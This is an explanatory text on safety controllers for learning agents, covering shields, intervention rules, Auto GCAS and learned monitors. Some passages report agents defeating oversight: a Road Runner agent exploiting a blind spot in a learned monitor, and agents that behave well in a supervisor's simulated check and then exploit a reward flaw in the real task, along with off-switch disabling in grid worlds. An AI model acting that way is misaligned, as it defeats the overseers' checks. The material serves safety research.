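Model errors and delays make a rule act too late. If the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared and take 0.1 seconds to respond, the accelerating car needs about 15 metres instead of 11.41, and a rule built on the original figures intervenes more than 3 metres too late.

Engineers can plan for the worse brakes, but intervening early causes problems too. If the car has to park 2 metres from the wall and the rule adds a fixed 3-metre buffer to the stopping distance, the car can never reach its parking place, however much it trains. A buffer based on weaker assumed brakes works better because it shrinks as the car slows. At 1 metre per second, even the pessimistic figures require only about a third of a metre. Early intervention also prevents the agent from gathering experience. Könighofer and colleagues warn that shields built on coarse models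 can become so restrictive that the agent doesn't explore properly or find its best policy.

Waiting until the last moment causes a different problem in training. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* argues that sudden switches near the safety boundary make the learning signal noisier. Its design blends the two commands instead:

executed action = (1 − λ) × agent's action + λ × fallback's action.

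The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The paper chooses the smallest λ that keeps the chance of a negative margin below a set tolerance. If the margin varies roughly in a straight line between the two actions, then

λ = (βσ − μ)/(m − μ + βσ),

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the margin under the agent's actions, m is the margin under the fallback, and β depends on the tolerance. For a 5% tolerance and normally distributed margins, β is about 1.64.

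Suppose the car is 11.2 metres from the wall, and the agent holds its speed on average but varies its acceleration at random as it explores. The margin after one step averages 0.2 metres, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.2 metres. Without the controller, the agent would exceed the limit 16% of the time. Full braking would leave a margin of 1.2 metres. The formula gives λ ≈ 0.1, so mixing 10% braking into the command cuts the risk to 5%. The design also allows a hard safety check, which could catch the remaining cases. In the full method, adjusting the sharpness of the transition makes the blending begin earlier or later.

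### Giving control back

The switching rule runs at every step, so it returns control as soon as the agent proposes an acceptable action. This can make the controller switch on and off rapidly. Suppose a car has a speed limit of 10 metres per second, and its agent always proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. At 9.9 metres per second, the proposal would take the car over the limit, so the fallback brakes for one 0.1-second step and the speed drops to 9.4. The agent then accelerates for three steps, reaches 10 and triggers the brakes again. The car stays within the limit but brakes hard nearly three times a second.

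The usual fix is to set a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. If the fallback keeps braking until the speed falls below 8 metres per second, interventions drop to about one every 1.4 seconds, but the average speed also falls from about 9.7 metres per second to 8.9. A smallest-correction filter avoids the problem in this example because it lets the car reach 10 and holds it there. Engineers can also impose a minimum time between changes, as the water tank's three-second rule does. A shield computed with that rule accounts for the waiting time.

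Like the recovery script in the previous section, the controller also needs a limit on attempts, because a stricter hand-back condition won't stop an agent from repeating a mistake. If the corridor robot backs a metre away from a trolley and returns control, the policy may drive at the trolley again. Backing up two metres only makes the loop longer.

When the agent is a person, the return of control also has to be obvious. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) consider what should happen after an automatic system has steered a light aircraft away from the ground. The autopilot could keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, return control at once, or go back to the previous mode. They call for visual and audible notices in each case, because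 a pilot who was disoriented a few seconds earlier may not realise whether the autopilot is still flying.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a controller that intervenes extremely late. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. The agent is a human pilot, who may have fainted in a tight turn or lost track of which way is up.

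The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a climb at 5 G (five times the force of gravity), and then returns control. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G and fell from above 3 miles to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from the ground when the aircraft recovered.

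The designers of the ground collision avoidance system for aircraft ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to building open-source versions, explains the consequences. The system switches itself off if it can't verify its orientation sensors, because a climb based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. It also stays inactive unless a crash is imminent, because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them. LeClair and colleagues likewise conclude that such a system must wait as long as it can while still avoiding enough collisions.

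A controller with a stronger fallback manoeuvre can wait longer before taking over. In a shallow dive at angle θ, an aircraft loses roughly v²(1 − cos θ)/((n − 1)g) of height while pulling up, where n is the pull in G and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second and 30 degrees, it loses about 210 metres in a 5-G pull-up and about 850 in a 2-G one. LeClair and colleagues report that civilian autopilots generally stay below 2 G, but their flight tests suggest that having several escape paths to choose from can partly make up for this. The FAA VAIL Project recommends at least three for slower aircraft: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side.

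The test pilots also had to decide whether the pilot could override a recovery. An excerpt published by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that the early design always allowed this. Mark Skoog, a member of the test team, said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum height. LeClair and colleagues nevertheless want civilian pilots to be able to disconnect the system immediately, in case it activates by mistake. A designer therefore has to judge whether a mistaken activation or a mistaken override is more likely.

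The Air Force had good reason to want such a system. Before it was introduced in September 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crashes in which a working aircraft flew into the ground had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an Air Force Research Laboratory article, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The system made its first save within months of its introduction, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep gun attack "at the very last possible second", an Air Force programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

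The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since 2014. An earlier statement from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a news report on Israel's plan to install the system, gives at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, citing an executive at Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

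These counts depend on a judgement that the pilot wouldn't have recovered alone. The student's instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the system had flown the recovery until they watched the cockpit recording. But there is little doubt when a pilot is unconscious and seconds from the ground, and the number of pilots saved has already passed the 10 that the Air Force once forecast for the F-16's remaining service life. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is weaker evidence, because officials were using that figure as a target before the system entered service.

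Auto GCAS can wait so long because the terrain doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 responds, and the pull-up is well tested. According to Shapiro, the test programme recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. At 95% confidence, that record is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560. That rate would be tolerable for a system that steps in about once a year across a fleet. But a learning agent that needed 100,000 interventions during training could crash about 180 times at the same rate, so its controller needs either a far more reliable fallback or a rule that acts earlier.

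## Learning the safety controller from data

All the controllers so far rely on something an engineer wrote down, such as a stopping-distance formula, a model of a water tank or a terrain map. Nobody has a comparable formula for a gripper pulling one block out of a pile, where the danger depends on friction, contact and what the camera can see. Engineers can try to learn the controller from data instead, and the monitor, the intervention rule and the fallback are each a separate learning problem.

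A monitor needs examples of actions labelled dangerous or harmless. An intervention rule also needs a penalty for false alarms, or it will learn to intervene constantly. A fallback needs examples of recovering from dangerous situations, or somewhere to practise doing so. All of this requires experience of failure or near-failure, which the controller is supposed to prevent, so the methods differ mainly in how they get that experience safely.

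### Imitating a person who blocks bad actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch agents learn to play Atari video games. When the person considered an agent's proposed action catastrophic, they blocked it, sent a safe action to the game and gave the agent a penalty in place of its reward. The program stored each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours at full game speed.

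The researchers defined one catastrophe for each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote touches the agent. Changing the agent's action at the last moment prevents any of these, so the person didn't need to be skilled at the games.

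The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not learned from, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

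An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment on the first level, because it then repeated part of that level instead of moving on to the harder second one. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. Saunders and colleagues think this position looked too different from the training examples for the Blocker to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

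In these experiments, the classifier learned when to block an action but not which action to take instead. The researchers wrote the replacement by hand for two games. In Pong it was "up", and in Space Invaders it was the agent's own action without "fire". In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again.

Human labour limits the method. The time a person must spend watching is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

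For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it attempted a catastrophe only once in about 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days, so a monitor takes far longer to train when the agent already behaves well. A similar problem arose in Space Invaders, where the agent stayed to the left of the left barrier after the person blocked its shots there, and so produced no examples for the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent further right.

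Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with the penalties but no blocking, and these never stopped causing catastrophes. Even the Pong agent trained under the Blocker kept attempting one about every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the policy and made it always take its most probable action. They conclude that continued learning made the network forget what it had learned about the danger, and their scheme keeps the Blocker on permanently.

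### Estimating the chance of failure

The Blocker suits catastrophes that the agent can still avoid at the last moment. A car that is 8 metres from a wall and needs 10 to stop should have had a warning earlier. A safety critic is a neural network that estimates the chance of failure at any later time if the agent takes a given action now. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one using only a signal I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic's estimate Q should satisfy

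Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what might happen next, and γ is a discount like the one applied to rewards.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and the critic's rating for "drive on" is 0.1. The robot drives on without a collision, but reaches a state where the critic's rating for its next action is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so training moves the first rating from 0.1 towards 0.4. Training repeats this over many recorded steps, minimising the squared difference between the two sides. High ratings gradually spread backwards from the crashes to the actions that led to them.

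The discount γ limits how early the critic can give a warning, because a failure that is certain to happen in k steps has a rating of γᵏ. For one simulated navigation task, *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) used a discount of 0.8 and intervened at ratings above 0.3. A certain crash rates 0.33 five steps ahead and 0.26 six steps ahead, so the controller can react to it at most five steps ahead. For another task, with a discount of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.2, the limit is three steps. A higher discount gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, high ratings spread so widely that the critic hardly distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones.

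An action's danger rating also depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. If the data come from an early, nearly random policy, even a cautious action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a policy that the critic is already filtering. This avoids undue pessimism, but the critic may rate an action as low-risk only because the filter will step in later. If engineers remove the filter, the ratings no longer reflect how the agent will behave.

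In the experiments, the agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures do little harm, then learns a harder one with the filter on. The filter samples several actions from the policy and discards any whose risk rating is above a threshold. If none passes, the agent takes the least risky one. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as one without the filter. A simulated hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often with the filter than with any other method, but an unfiltered agent learned to turn it better. Raising the threshold allowed more risk. At 0.05, an agent in a navigation task went the long way round two lava pits, and at 0.2 it went between them.

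Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the agent's risk stays below the threshold, but only under strong assumptions, which they don't claim their experiments satisfy. The critic's estimates must be exact, and the practice data must cover every state and action that the agent meets later. The agent must also always have an action that avoids immediate failure, which isn't true of a fast car heading for a wall half a metre away.

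### Learning how actions change a measurement

Some dangers show up in a measurement that changes smoothly, such as a temperature or a distance. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use a small neural network to learn how actions affect such a measurement over a single step:

next reading ≈ current reading + g(s) · a.

The action a is a list of numbers, and g(s) lists how strongly each of them affects the reading in state s. Because the formula is linear in the action, a few lines of arithmetic give the smallest safe correction. If the limit is C, the "safety layer" executes a − λg, where

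λ = max(0, (current reading + g · a − C) / (g · g)).

Suppose a server room is at 26.0 °C with a limit of 26.5 °C, and the policy proposes cutting the fan speed and the water flow by one unit each. If g is (0.6, 0.8), the model predicts 26.0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 27.4 °C, which is 0.9 °C above the limit. Since g · g is 1, λ is 0.9. The layer reduces the two cuts to 0.46 and 0.28, which lowers the predicted temperature to 26.5 °C. It reduces the water cut more because water flow has a larger effect on the temperature. This is a smallest-correction filter with a learned model in place of a control barrier function.

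For each of four simulated tasks, Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions and fitted the model to them. They then trained ten agents per task with the safety layer on, and none broke a limit. Agents that received penalties near the boundary instead of the safety layer often broke limits, at every width of penalty zone the researchers tried. The model's prediction error was a poor guide to its quality. When the researchers collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted more accurately but the layer protected the agent less well, apparently because the data was less varied.

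The layer looks only one step ahead, so it needs a buffer to allow for inertia. In a simulated task where a spaceship flies down a corridor, the buffer was 5% of the corridor's width. This was enough for the spaceship's slow manoeuvres, but a similar buffer wouldn't help a car that needs 10 metres to stop. The arithmetic also assumes that only one limit matters at a time.

### Remembering past catastrophes

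In other cases an agent can discover a danger only by failing. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a program that records each catastrophic action in a table, together with the state in which the agent took it. A shield then permanently blocks that action in that state. In a simulated grid with lava on some tiles, the agent never repeated a mistake. Ten agents that shared a table learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

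The shield also prevented stalls. Several of the other methods produced agents that hardly moved, because the penalty for stepping onto lava was far larger than the reward for reaching the goal. When the goal varied between three corners, the agents trained with every other method learned to stand still. The shielded agent learned the best policy after 30,000 steps on average.

A table of recorded mistakes works only if the same states recur, which is rare outside a grid. If a corridor robot hits a trolley after driving on from 0.900 metres away, the table won't stop it from driving on at 0.901 metres. Shperberg and colleagues point out that a neural network could generalise from the recorded mistakes but might let some of them happen again, so they suggest combining a network with a table.

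The program also needs information about which action caused a failure. If a car hits a wall, the last action before the impact is usually not the cause, because the crash was already unavoidable. The table should contain the earlier action that left the car too little distance to stop. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives this information. In practice, they suggest, engineers could run a simulator backwards from the crash or have experts investigate, as they do after aviation accidents.

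### Learning when to switch, and how much to blend

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, learn only the rule for when to intervene. Their simulated six-rotor drone has to stay inside a permitted area. The fallback, which they take as given, cuts the motors and opens a parachute, ending the flight. At each step, the learned switch either lets the autopilot continue or opens the parachute. The penalty is 1 for leaving the area and α, a number the engineers choose, for opening the parachute. If we ignore discounting and the option of waiting, the best rule is to open the parachute when the chance of leaving the area exceeds α, so an α of 0.1 means tolerating a 10% risk.

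The switch is a weighted sum of a few features, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the distance and direction to the nearest boundary. Lazarus and colleagues chose this form because engineers can verify it more easily than a neural network. Ordinary random exploration would make the weights hard to learn, because it would keep ending flights early. If the switch opened the parachute at random on 0.5% of steps, only 8% of 500-step flights would avoid it, so few training flights would complete the mission. In the simulations, the learned switch consistently did better than a hand-designed one.

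Such a switch learns from flights with one particular autopilot. A learning agent keeps changing, so a switch trained on its early behaviour may respond wrongly to its later behaviour. Miller and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to find a switching rule, but combine it with reachability analysis, which computes the states a system could enter. They report that, in simulations with aircraft models, their method can guarantee safety while leaving the experimental controller in control for more of the time than existing methods.

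*Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) blends a learned policy with a hand-written controller at every step, giving more influence to whichever is less uncertain. The standard formula for fusing two normal distributions weights each command by 1 divided by its variance. Suppose the hand-written controller commands 0.4 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, while a barely trained policy commands 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The weights are 25 and 4, so the robot drives at 0.48 metres per second. If training reduces the policy's standard deviation to 0.05, its weight rises to 400 and the robot drives at 0.96.

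In an unfamiliar place the policy should become less certain, which shifts influence back to the hand-written controller. Rana and colleagues keep that controller in the deployed robot for this reason. They tested the method on a navigation task and a reaching task, and moved policies trained in simulation directly onto real robots. The method assumes that the hand-written controller is safe and that the policy's uncertainty is accurate, since a network that is confidently wrong will outweigh the controller when it shouldn't. Blending can also fail when both commands are good. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the average command steers the robot into the pillar.

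### Learning the fallback

Thananjeyan and colleagues train both the monitor and the fallback. One policy learns the task, while a separate recovery policy learns to choose actions that the safety critic rates as low-risk. The recovery policy takes over whenever the critic rates the task policy's proposed action above a risk threshold.

Before training, the researchers staged some failures. For the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a simulated gripper had to lift one block without toppling the others. The researchers recorded 20,000 steps of this task, 363 of which showed a failure. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps but got much worse with fewer. Skipping the pretraining of the critic and recovery policy did far more harm than pretraining them and then leaving them unchanged during training.

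The paper scores each method by its ratio of task successes to safety violations. Its own method's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than that of the best earlier method in the simulated tasks, and 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to steer its instrument around printed obstacles using camera images. The robot result is based on three runs per method. Because the ratio also rises with more successes, a threefold gain doesn't necessarily mean a third as many collisions.

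Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was in control when each violation happened. In the simulated block task, it was in control for 95% to 98% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed or started too late. On the real robot, it was in control for none of them, so the critic had missed the danger every time and a better recovery policy wouldn't have helped. Engineers who record only the total number of violations can't tell whether to improve the critic or the recovery policy.

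The paper suggests that where a recovery policy is hard to learn, the critic could be used to call a person instead. But for one version of the block task, the paper used a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35. With those settings, the alarm goes off at most six steps ahead, even when failure is certain, so a person could help only if the robot can pause safely.

A person can also teach the fallback directly. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes earlier work by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a design for robots that learn in the real world, trains a separate intervention agent alongside the task policy. This agent learns when to step in, what correction to make and when to return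 control. A human can still take over as a last resort.

### Rare failures and blind spots

Failures are rare in ordinary data, so a useless monitor can look accurate. If one step in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.999% of the time. The share of catastrophes a monitor catches is a fairer measure, but there are few catastrophes to test on. As with the F-16's automatic pull-ups, a perfect record doesn't rule out future failures. A monitor that catches all 120 catastrophes in a test set could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 2.5% of catastrophes in use.

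Staged failures provide examples only of dangers that somebody anticipated. A robot that has practised bumping into trolleys has learned little about glass doors. A network still gives a rating in situations unlike its training data, but the rating may be badly wrong. This is a particular problem for a learning agent because it encounters new situations as it explores and improves. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the problem of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

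The Road Runner failure is the strongest argument against relying on a learned monitor alone. Suppose a monitor wrongly allows one dangerous action in 1,000. These actions may stay rare if they earn the agent nothing, but if one of them earns extra reward, training makes it more common, and soon most of the dangerous actions the agent proposes are ones the monitor allows. The error rate on a test set collected beforehand can't reveal this, because the agent hadn't yet learned to favor that action.

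In Pong, even an agent trained to seek the forbidden area couldn't get past the Blocker, so blind spots aren't inevitable. But a programmer with access to the paddle's position could write a one-line rule to keep it out of that area. Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose simple catastrophes for Pong and Space Invaders, and the learned monitor fell short in the one game where the danger was varied. Their results therefore support learned monitors most strongly where a rule would be easiest to write by hand.

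### Caution, calibration and a simple rule underneath

One response is to make the estimates cautious. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two copies of the safety critic and use the higher of the two ratings. This protects against errors that differ between the copies, but both learn from the same data and can miss the same danger. *ActSafe* (2024) learns a model of the environment and tracks the model's uncertainty. It considers only policies that remain safe under pessimistic assumptions, and tries those that should reduce its uncertainty most. The paper proves that exploration is safe if the system's dynamics satisfy a mathematical regularity condition. In larger benchmark tasks, some using camera images, it reports significantly fewer violations rather than none. Too much caution also makes an agent stall, as it did on the lava grid.

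Engineers can also calibrate the threshold at which the controller steps in. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that the Blocker stops many harmless actions too, then raising it until the agent can learn the task. Srinivasan and colleagues set theirs during practice, because finding the right value by trial and error on the real task would be unsafe. A threshold chosen this way is reliable only while the agent keeps proposing the kinds of action the engineers calibrated it on. Saunders and colleagues therefore propose bringing the person back for further rounds of labelling as the agent changes. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier method, ThriftyDAgger, that bases interventions on both how new a situation is and how risky it looks.

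The most convincing protection is a simple hand-written rule that backs up the learned one, as in Simplex. Dalal and colleagues describe industrial systems in which such a rule takes over at a limit set below the dangerous level. Their learned layer makes these costly takeovers rarer, and if it fails, the plant still has the hand-written rule. That rule also makes it safer to collect the layer's training data with random actions.

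For the corridor robot, the braking rule would stay in place and a safety critic could only add interventions. The critic might slow the robot on a wet floor or near a blind corner, conditions the braking rule ignores. If the critic misses a danger, the robot is no less safe than with the braking rule alone, and a false alarm only slows it down. Letting the critic cancel the braking rule would remove this protection, because the agent could then exploit the critic's errors. The stall timer also has to work independently of the critic, since a critic that rates every movement as dangerous would otherwise hold the robot still indefinitely.

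## Why a training-only controller differs from a permanent one

Once the corridor robot's safety controller is switched off after training, a dangerous proposal from the policy leads to a collision instead of a short stop. Training gave the policy no reason to avoid such proposals, and it may never have included the collisions they cause.

### Two routes to the ward

Suppose the robot can reach a hospital ward by two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but passes a doorway that the robot's sensors can't see into, and on one trip in five somebody steps out. The slow route earns 8 and has no such doorway. In the training building, the safety controller reads ceiling cameras and stops the robot in time, and the delay reduces the reward by 1. Without the controller, the robot hits the person, and the reward is −100 instead of 10.

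With the controller active, the fast route is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 9.8,

so training settles on it. Without the controller, it is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12,

and the slow route is still worth 8. The learning algorithm has found the best policy for the environment it trained in, so further training with the controller on will only confirm the choice.

Without the controller, the fast route is better only if somebody steps out on fewer than about 1.8% of trips. With it, the fast route would be better even if somebody stepped out every time, because it would earn a reward of 9 and the slow route earns 8. A rescue would have to lower the reward by more than 10 before the agent learned to take the slow route, which is why some training methods add a penalty for each intervention.

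To put this generally, let J(π) be the expected return when policy π acts alone, and let C(π) be the behaviour that results when controller C replaces some of its actions. Training with the controller looks for the policy with the highest J(C(π)), but deployment without it delivers J(π). A trip goes the same way with or without the controller until the first intervention, so

J(C(π)) − J(π) = p × (average value of a rescued trip − average value of the same trip without a rescue),

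where p is the chance that a trip needs a rescue. In the example this is 0.2 × (9 + 100) = 21.8, the difference between 9.8 and −12. If removing the controller is to cost less than 0.1 per trip, the policy must need a rescue on fewer than about one trip in 1,100.

A policy can also be unsafe without the controller even when it has all the information it needs. Suppose the robot's own camera can see into the doorway, so the policy could brake by itself. During training, the controller brakes when somebody steps out, whatever the policy proposes, so a policy that proposes "brake" and one that proposes "drive on" both earn 9 in that case. The two policies also have the same average in training, 9.8, so the training reward gives no basis for choosing the safe one. Without the controller, the policy that proposes braking still averages 9.8, but the one that proposes driving on averages −12.

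*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes the same change of environment. With a safety filter on, the agent learns in a safe environment instead of the true, unsafe one, and may come to depend on the filter. The paper doesn't treat this as a problem, because it assumes the filter stays on.

The changed environment can also affect behaviour that the controller was not meant to govern. In *ShieldNN* (2020), driving agents learned to follow a track while a filter kept them away from obstacles. Agents trained with the filter hit the curb more often than agents trained without it, both during training and in later tests.

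### Algorithms that ignore interventions

Whether a policy learns to rely on rescues also depends on the learning algorithm. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, with a function P(a | π, s). This is the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the policy is π. For the doorway controller, the probability of "brake" is 1 whenever somebody steps out.

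Some algorithms, such as evolution strategies, try out variations of a policy and favour those that earn more in total. Langlois and Everitt show that this objective leads to the best policy for the environment *with* the interventions. Q-learning works differently. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state, and after every step it updates the estimate for the action that the environment received:

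Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets the size of the update, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum runs over all actions a′, as though the agent will be free to take whichever is best. The intervention function doesn't appear in the formula, so if Q-learning converges, it converges to the best policy for the environment without the interventions.

Learning to act as if the controller will not intervene is useful when the controller is used only in training, but it can be harmful if the interventions will continue. Langlois and Everitt tested both situations in small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Agents trained with Q-learning left the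 off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with evolution strategies did the opposite.

Whether Q-learning learns for an environment with the controller or without it can depend on which action the program records. If the program records the action that the policy proposed instead of the one that the environment received, the controller's interventions become part of the environment, and Q-learning takes them into account. Switching between the two can take a single line of code.

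An algorithm that takes the controller into account may also learn to get around it. In a third experiment, the agent could earn extra reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. Before the real task, a supervisor simulated the policy and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor stopped it every time. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning's result arguably preferable despite the lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious. Permanent controllers carry this risk too, since a policy that has learned to get around one will keep doing so.

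### What the agent never experiences

Q-learning's guarantee requires the agent to carry out every action in every state again and again, but a safety controller is designed to prevent some of those actions. Agents usually explore by taking random actions now and then, but Langlois and Everitt point out that this doesn't guarantee enough exploration when something else can modify the actions.

At the doorway, the controller brakes every time somebody steps out. If the robot's camera can see the person, the estimate for "brake" in that state approaches 9, but the estimate for "drive on" stays at its starting value. Once the controller is removed, the robot will brake by itself if that value was 0, but will drive into the person if it was 20, as it might be in a program that uses high starting values to encourage exploration. The agent hasn't learned anything about collisions in either case.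 A neural network would instead estimate the value of driving on from similar situations, such as an empty corridor, where driving on is usually right.

An agent trained with a safety controller lacks experience of the states beyond the controller's boundary. For example, if a braking rule keeps a robot from getting closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance, the policy never has to act in that region. After the rule is removed, a small misjudgement can take the robot there, and the policy has had no practice in getting out. A permanent controller leaves the same gap in the agent's experience, but the gap matters only if the controller fails.

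Wrong incentives and missing experience need different remedies. A heavy penalty for each rescue would discourage the policy from taking the fast route but wouldn't teach it to recover from a near miss. Practising near misses in a simulator would teach it to recover, but the policy may still choose the route that needs rescues if the penalty for them stays low.

Missing experience can also cost the finished agent some performance. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, train agents with a controller, penalise interventions and deploy the agents without it. They prove that the final policy's return falls short of the best safe policy's by at most

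2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P is the chance that the best safe policy would trigger the controller, and ε measures how far the training algorithm fell short of its own optimum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ at 0.99 the highest possible return is 100. If P is 1%, the first term allows a loss of 2, and if P is 20%, it allows a loss of 40. The loss arises because the controller keeps the agent out of places where the best policy would go. An overcautious controller can therefore make the policy worse even after engineers have removed it.

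### What each kind of controller needs

A training-only controller works for a limited time in conditions that engineers choose, while a permanent one has to work wherever the machine goes and with whatever it carries.

| Requirement | Training-only controller | Permanent controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Can pause a simulator while it computes | Must finish within each control step |
| Sensors | Can read a simulator's hidden data or laboratory cameras | Can count only on what the deployed machine has |
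| Computing power | Can use a data centre | Usually shares the machine's own computer with the policy |
| Human labour | A person can watch for hours or weeks | Somebody would have to watch every machine in use |
| Reliability | Must last through training, where engineers can limit the damage | Must last for years across a whole fleet |
| False alarms | Cost experience and can narrow what the policy learns | Interrupt work and can cause accidents |
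| Unfamiliar conditions | Engineers can stop training and extend the controller | Must cope, or fail safely, without warning |

Some controllers can only be used during training. Wagener and colleagues give the example of planning that takes too much computation to run afterwards. A planner that needs 2 seconds to check each 0.1-second step makes a simulation 20 times slower, which may be acceptable, but a real car at 10 metres per second would travel 20 metres before the first check finished. Human supervision has a similar limit. One person can watch a robot through 100 hours of training, but watching 500 robots for 4,000 hours each per year would take 2 million hours.

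Hidden information makes a training-only controller more accurate, but the policy can develop bad habits as a result. In the first example, the policy can't learn to imitate the controller's braking because it can't see the ceiling camera data. It can only learn to avoid the doorway or slow down before reaching it, and it has no incentive to do either while the controller keeps rescuing it.

Any extra information that the policy uses must stay available after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) gave some agents a shield and a state estimator, a program that uses past observations to work out which states the environment could be in. The researchers could switch off the shield after training, but they note that an agent that takes the estimator's output as an input can't run without the estimator.

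False alarms matter much more after deployment than during training. Suppose a monitor checks for danger ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or about every 17 minutes. In a simulator this wastes a little time, but a car that brakes hard every 17 minutes in traffic could cause rear-end collisions, and its engineers would be tempted to delay the automatic braking or turn it off.

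How reliable a controller must be also depends on how many rescues it performs. If 1,000 deployed robots each need one rescue a day, a controller that fails once in 10,000 rescues will allow about 36 collisions a year. In a training run with 100,000 rescues, the same controller would allow about ten, but engineers can lower the robot's speed, pad the obstacles and keep people out during training.

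A simple permanent rule may do better than the policy in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a braking formula works for a kind of trolley the robot has never encountered, if the sensors detect it.

### Whose failures count as unsafe exploration

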